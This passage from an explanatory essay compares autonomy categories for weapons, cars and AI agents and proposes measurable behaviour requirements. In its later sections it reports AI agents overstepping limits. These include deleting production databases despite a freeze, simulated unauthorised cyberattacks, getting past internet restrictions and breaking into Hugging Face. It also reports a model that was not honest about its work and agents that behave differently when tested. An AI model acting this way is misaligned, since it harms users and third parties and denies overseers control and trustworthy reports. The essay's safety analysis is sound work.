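|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a particular aircraft | Operator | No |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles | Weapon | No |
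| The same gun when used against people | Weapon | Yes |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model | Weapon | Yes |
| Microwave device that stalls the engines of vehicles it selects | Weapon | No |

The gun has the same autonomy in both rows but a different target. The drone, with identical software, would be semi-autonomous if an operator had sent it after one particular formation of tanks. The directive counts a formation as a specific target, but not a model of tank.

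The directive requires every category of weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It permits weapons that select targets themselves, so this can't mean that a person must approve every shot. The judgement may lie in deciding when, where and against what to activate the weapon. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A bill in Congress would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, but according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill doesn't explain what human judgement should involve either.

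The directive requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. Testers must try it against an enemy who adapts, and the directive's definition of failure includes the effects of jamming and decoys. After a software change, they must check that critical safety features still work. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission or intended targets of an approved autonomous weapon can require a new senior review.

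Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, so a weapon cannot meet the requirement by never firing. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, and leaves a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The weakest point is the boundary of the semi-autonomous category. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous even if software finds, identifies and prioritises targets, as long as an operator makes the final selection. It therefore stays outside senior review even if the operator accepts every suggestion within two seconds. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* makes a related case for updating the definition of a weapon system to include the whole chain from finding a target to striking it. The rules would then cover the software that shapes the operator's choice.

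In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a revision within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The deadline passed on 3 September, and news coverage has not reported a new version, though one may exist. The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. In ISO 26262, controllability is a percentage of people who succeed. The military definition would be easier to test if it also stated how many operators must succeed, and how quickly.

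Written requirements also need people to apply them. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a separate set of principles for responsible AI. Not all of the projects were weapons. Four said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

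### What the categories decide

| Rules | What depends on a category | What depends on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| British cars | Whether a person in the car answers for its driving | Whether the government may authorise the feature, and where |
| UN car regulations | Which regulation applies | Whether the car gets approval |
| Ships | Whether the code applies | Whether the ship is as safe as a conventional one |
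| US weapons | Whether senior officials must review the weapon | Whether the weapon passes review and testing |

Law seems to need categories for liability. A court can't decide from a failure rate whether a person committed an offence, and people need to know their duties before they get into the car. But two or three roles are enough, and they can describe the person instead of ranking the machine's autonomy. Even a role isn't always necessary for compensation. Under existing British law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

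Categories also direct scrutiny with little effort, which matters because the Pentagon's senior officials can't review every missile. But they give developers a reason to keep their systems in the categories that get less scrutiny. This is harder to do when a category is based on the target and the possible harm than when it is based only on who makes the final selection.

A role can still depend on a measured behaviour. In Britain, the user-in-charge becomes liable for the driving again once a set period has passed after the car issues a transition demand. A 10-second period could end well before the person was driving properly, since Hawkins and colleagues cite drivers who needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily. To set the period fairly, the government needs tests of how quickly ordinary people take over.

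## Levels and behaviour requirements for AI agents

British law assigns a role to the person in a self-driving car instead of ranking the car, and an influential scale for AI agents similarly assigns roles to their users. An AI agent is, roughly, software built on a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending email. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the term has no standard definition, so researchers may use it for systems that need different tests.

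### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They set five levels by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans | Starting or approving each action |
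| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Taking over at any point, with a shared view of progress |
| 3 | Consultant | Does most of the work but asks for advice and preferences | Giving detailed feedback, not just a yes or no |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approving such actions and setting when the agent must ask |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything alone | An emergency off switch |

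If a user wants a report on the economic effects of generative AI, a level 1 agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. A level 4 agent does the research itself and asks the user only for things like passwords and approval of the report's format. Both agents can have the same model, tools and computer, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can give a very capable agent low autonomy by making it ask before every step. An agent that runs all day unsupervised can have high autonomy even if it can only use a calculator.

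They also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would give an independent body a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, modelled on a safety case, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own tests, then certify a maximum level for that combination of model, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing any of these.

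The suggested test for an agent's level is less convincing. Testers first run the agent without help, and if its score reaches a chosen threshold, it is rated level 5. If not, they add approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes. This measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, so its level again depends on its capability. A careless agent that never asks permission and fails half its tasks could miss the threshold for level 5, even though it always acts alone. An approver would learn more from how often the agent acts when it should have asked, which is the failure rate of a behaviour requirement.

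### Adding consequences to the scale

Two proposals from 2026 keep these levels but also account for what the agent can affect. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) treat levels 1 and 2 as low risk, levels 3 and 4 as medium, and level 5 as high. They also score each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as whether its actions are reversible and how many people a failure could affect. A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the top risk tier. In one of their examples, a tool that only supports human decisions, at level 1 or 2, is in that tier because it handles regulated data.

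Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is subjective. They give their example commerce agent a 1 for its authority to act, although it can execute purchases and payments. In their rubric, a 1 is for read-only or advisory systems and a 3 is for full authority over transactions. A 3 would move the agent from medium to high risk.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, put consequences on a separate scale, which they call agency:

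1. The agent works only with the text it is given.
2. It uses local tools that can't reach outside systems.
3. It reads outside sources but can't change them.
4. It makes changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It makes changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment.

They keep the scales apart because a human's approval doesn't make a payment any easier to reverse.

The two proposals differ on an agent that reads new legislation all day and posts summaries to an internal dashboard. Safin and Balta consider it workable even under strict rules because it can't alter any official record. Liu and colleagues put it in the top tier solely because it has level 5 autonomy, which means it may need approval from the organisation's board. Safin and Balta's answer seems more sensible, provided that people check the summaries before relying on them.

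In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, an agent sorts a public body's incoming documents and emails them to the right department. The designers considered having an expert approve every email, but dropped the idea once they expected few enough misdirected documents. The agent still sends uncertain cases to an expert. The designers therefore based the autonomy level on an expected error rate, which the paper doesn't give. Safin and Balta class these emails as reversible, which is doubtful if one discloses personal data to the wrong person.

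*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes explicitly linking a robot's autonomy level to its performance. Each level would apply to one robot doing one kind of task at one site. For one middle level, the robot would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400. By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* bound, one intervention in 400 hours is compatible with a true rate of about 1.2 per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit. Eide and Holt, whose company developed the scheme, describe the thresholds as unvalidated proposals.

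### Failures at low and high autonomy

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents fail in new ways as they become more autonomous. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents and found 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then checked each candidate against its source reports, which left 695 incidents.

They sorted these into 12 types of failure, such as users not being able to see what an agent is doing, or having no effective way to repair the damage. They coded autonomy as low if the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent acted by itself in between. They counted 453 low-autonomy and 242 high-autonomy incidents. Two researchers coded 139 of the incidents independently and agreed closely on autonomy, with a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement.

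All 12 types of failure occurred in both groups, and the high-autonomy cases needed no new type, but the failures took different forms. For example, "no effective repair" included a low-autonomy chatbot that repeated false accusations against a journalist three days after these had been removed, and a high-autonomy coding agent that deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache.

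The finding has several limitations, most of which Wang and colleagues raise themselves:

- They developed the types from a collection in which low-autonomy incidents predominate. A collection of mostly high-autonomy incidents might have produced different types.
- The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so some of the differences may come from newer products or from what journalists chose to report.
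- The high-autonomy group includes both users who approved a plan beforehand and users who only saw a summary afterwards.
- The searches missed some incidents. In a sample of 280 records that the searches had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that roughly 230 are missing overall. All 23 fitted the existing types.

The types are also broad, so it's not very surprising that no new one was needed. "Boundary violation", for example, covers both an image generator that lightened a student's skin and an agent that bought groceries without permission.

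Public reports can't show how common each failure is. Still, 54 of the 60 cases in which people had no time to intervene were at high autonomy, while about a third of all incidents were. In one of those 60 cases, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

The grocery case also shows how an agent's designed level can differ from its level in use. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Feng and colleagues list Operator at level 2, where the user is a collaborator who can take over at any point. Wang and colleagues coded the purchase as high autonomy because they based the rating on the role people actually had when the failure occurred.

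### Why the success rate matters

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. In 2025, using its original set of tasks, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes. For an 80% success rate, the estimate was 27 minutes.

METR fits a curve on which the odds of success change by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. These two figures imply that halving the length multiplies the odds by about 1.5, which allows a rough extrapolation:

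| Success rate | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | About 7 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99% | About 7 seconds (extrapolated) |

The last row is too far from the other figures to take literally, but it shows that someone who needs 99% reliability learns little from the claim that an agent "can do five-hour tasks".

Newer models do much better. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's update of January 2026, the 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes. By May, METR estimated a 50% figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the limit of what METR's tasks can measure reliably. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in May 2026 that the 80% figure was doubling about every four months.

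None of these figures measures safety. An agent that gives up and one that deletes the user's files both fail the task, but an approver would want a separate rate for each kind of failure.

### A decision that turned on behaviour

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in late September 2026 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

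Assigning the model an autonomy level would not have revealed either problem. OpenAI had planned to put the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, where a developer could have given it the same level as its predecessor. A level 4 agent is supposed to ask before taking consequential actions, but labelling an agent level 4 does not show that it does so.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning that a model gives up when it meets difficulties. The waste-store robot has a similar trade-off between keeping its distance and finishing its patrol. For a hypothetical agent that repairs a company's booking software, the requirements might include the following (the figures are illustrative):

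| Behaviour | Condition | Required action | Tolerated failures | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in scope | The next step needs a system outside the task's list | Stop and ask | 1 in 10,000 such steps | Staged tasks whose easiest solution is out of scope |
| Report accurately | A task ends | List every change and anything unfinished | 1 task in 1,000 | Comparison with a log that the agent can't edit |
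| Protect data | The agent deletes something | Keep a recoverable copy for 30 days | 1 in a million deletions | Review and testing of the storage software |
| Finish the work | A tester can reproduce the bug | Fix it without breaking anything else | 1 bug in 5 | Trial repairs that engineers check |

The last row rules out an agent that stays in scope by asking about everything. The data rule should be the easiest to assure, because ordinary storage software can enforce it whatever the agent does.

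Measured rates for staying in scope can fall far short of such targets. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports AISI's tests of the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The attacks were simulated and OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. But in some runs the model carried on after AISI had told it explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope.

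### Safety cases for training

A safety case written just before release would come too late for some of these problems. Mint reports that many of the known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. In 2024, Buhl, Sett and colleagues had proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it, as well as to deploy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already covers models the company has deployed externally and, for risks from circumventing oversight, some that it uses internally.

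Safety cases are difficult to apply to training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deployment in a given context, but a system in training keeps changing, so evidence about one version may not apply to a later one. The argument would therefore have to rely mostly on what surrounds the model, as Adelard recommends for components that nobody can fully specify. A developer could specify which systems a training run can reach, how quickly a monitor must detect a breach, and what finding would stop the run.

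### Engineering lessons on the open internet

The waste-store robot works in one room, while an agent with a web browser can encounter almost anything. Websites change without notice, and some contain text written to manipulate agents. Nobody can list all the hazardous scenarios in such a context, so the York method works only if the developer first narrows the context.

One way to do this is Safin and Balta's "tool fencing", in which the tool itself rejects any request outside fixed bounds. This is much stronger than an instruction in the prompt, which Wang and colleagues describe as a request that the agent weighs against others. In one of their cases, a coding agent deleted a production database despite an explicit freeze on changes. Because the fence is a safety function, it needs its own failure rate and tests.

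Agents can usually pause safely before an action, which is an advantage over cars and aircraft. Developers can extend this advantage with what Safin and Balta call "write staging", where the agent's changes wait in a draft until someone commits them. Write staging doesn't help if an agent stops halfway through a change it is already making to a live system.

The lesson from nuclear power about response times applies directly to AI agents. If an agent can delete a database in nine seconds, the safety case can't rely on a person to notice and stop it. The calculation from demand rates also applies. If agents face a million decisions a day about whether to act outside their scope, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 violations a day.

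Redundancy is less promising because agents built on the same model may share its faults, just as Sizewell B's four channels shared their software. Using one agent to check another may therefore add little protection. Failures can also involve many agents at once. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

Another problem with testing is that an agent, unlike a brake, may behave differently when it is being tested. AISI warned that awareness of the simulation could have influenced GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. If so, even 30,000 failure-free trials, the number needed to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, might not show how an agent behaves in real use. Developers can make tests more realistic and monitor agents after release, but relying on monitoring after release exposes the public to some of the risk.

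The people at risk may have no connection with the user. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a gym's booking system. When asked to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. Requiring the user's approval wouldn't have given that member any say, so the developer would have had to prevent the agent from changing other people's bookings.
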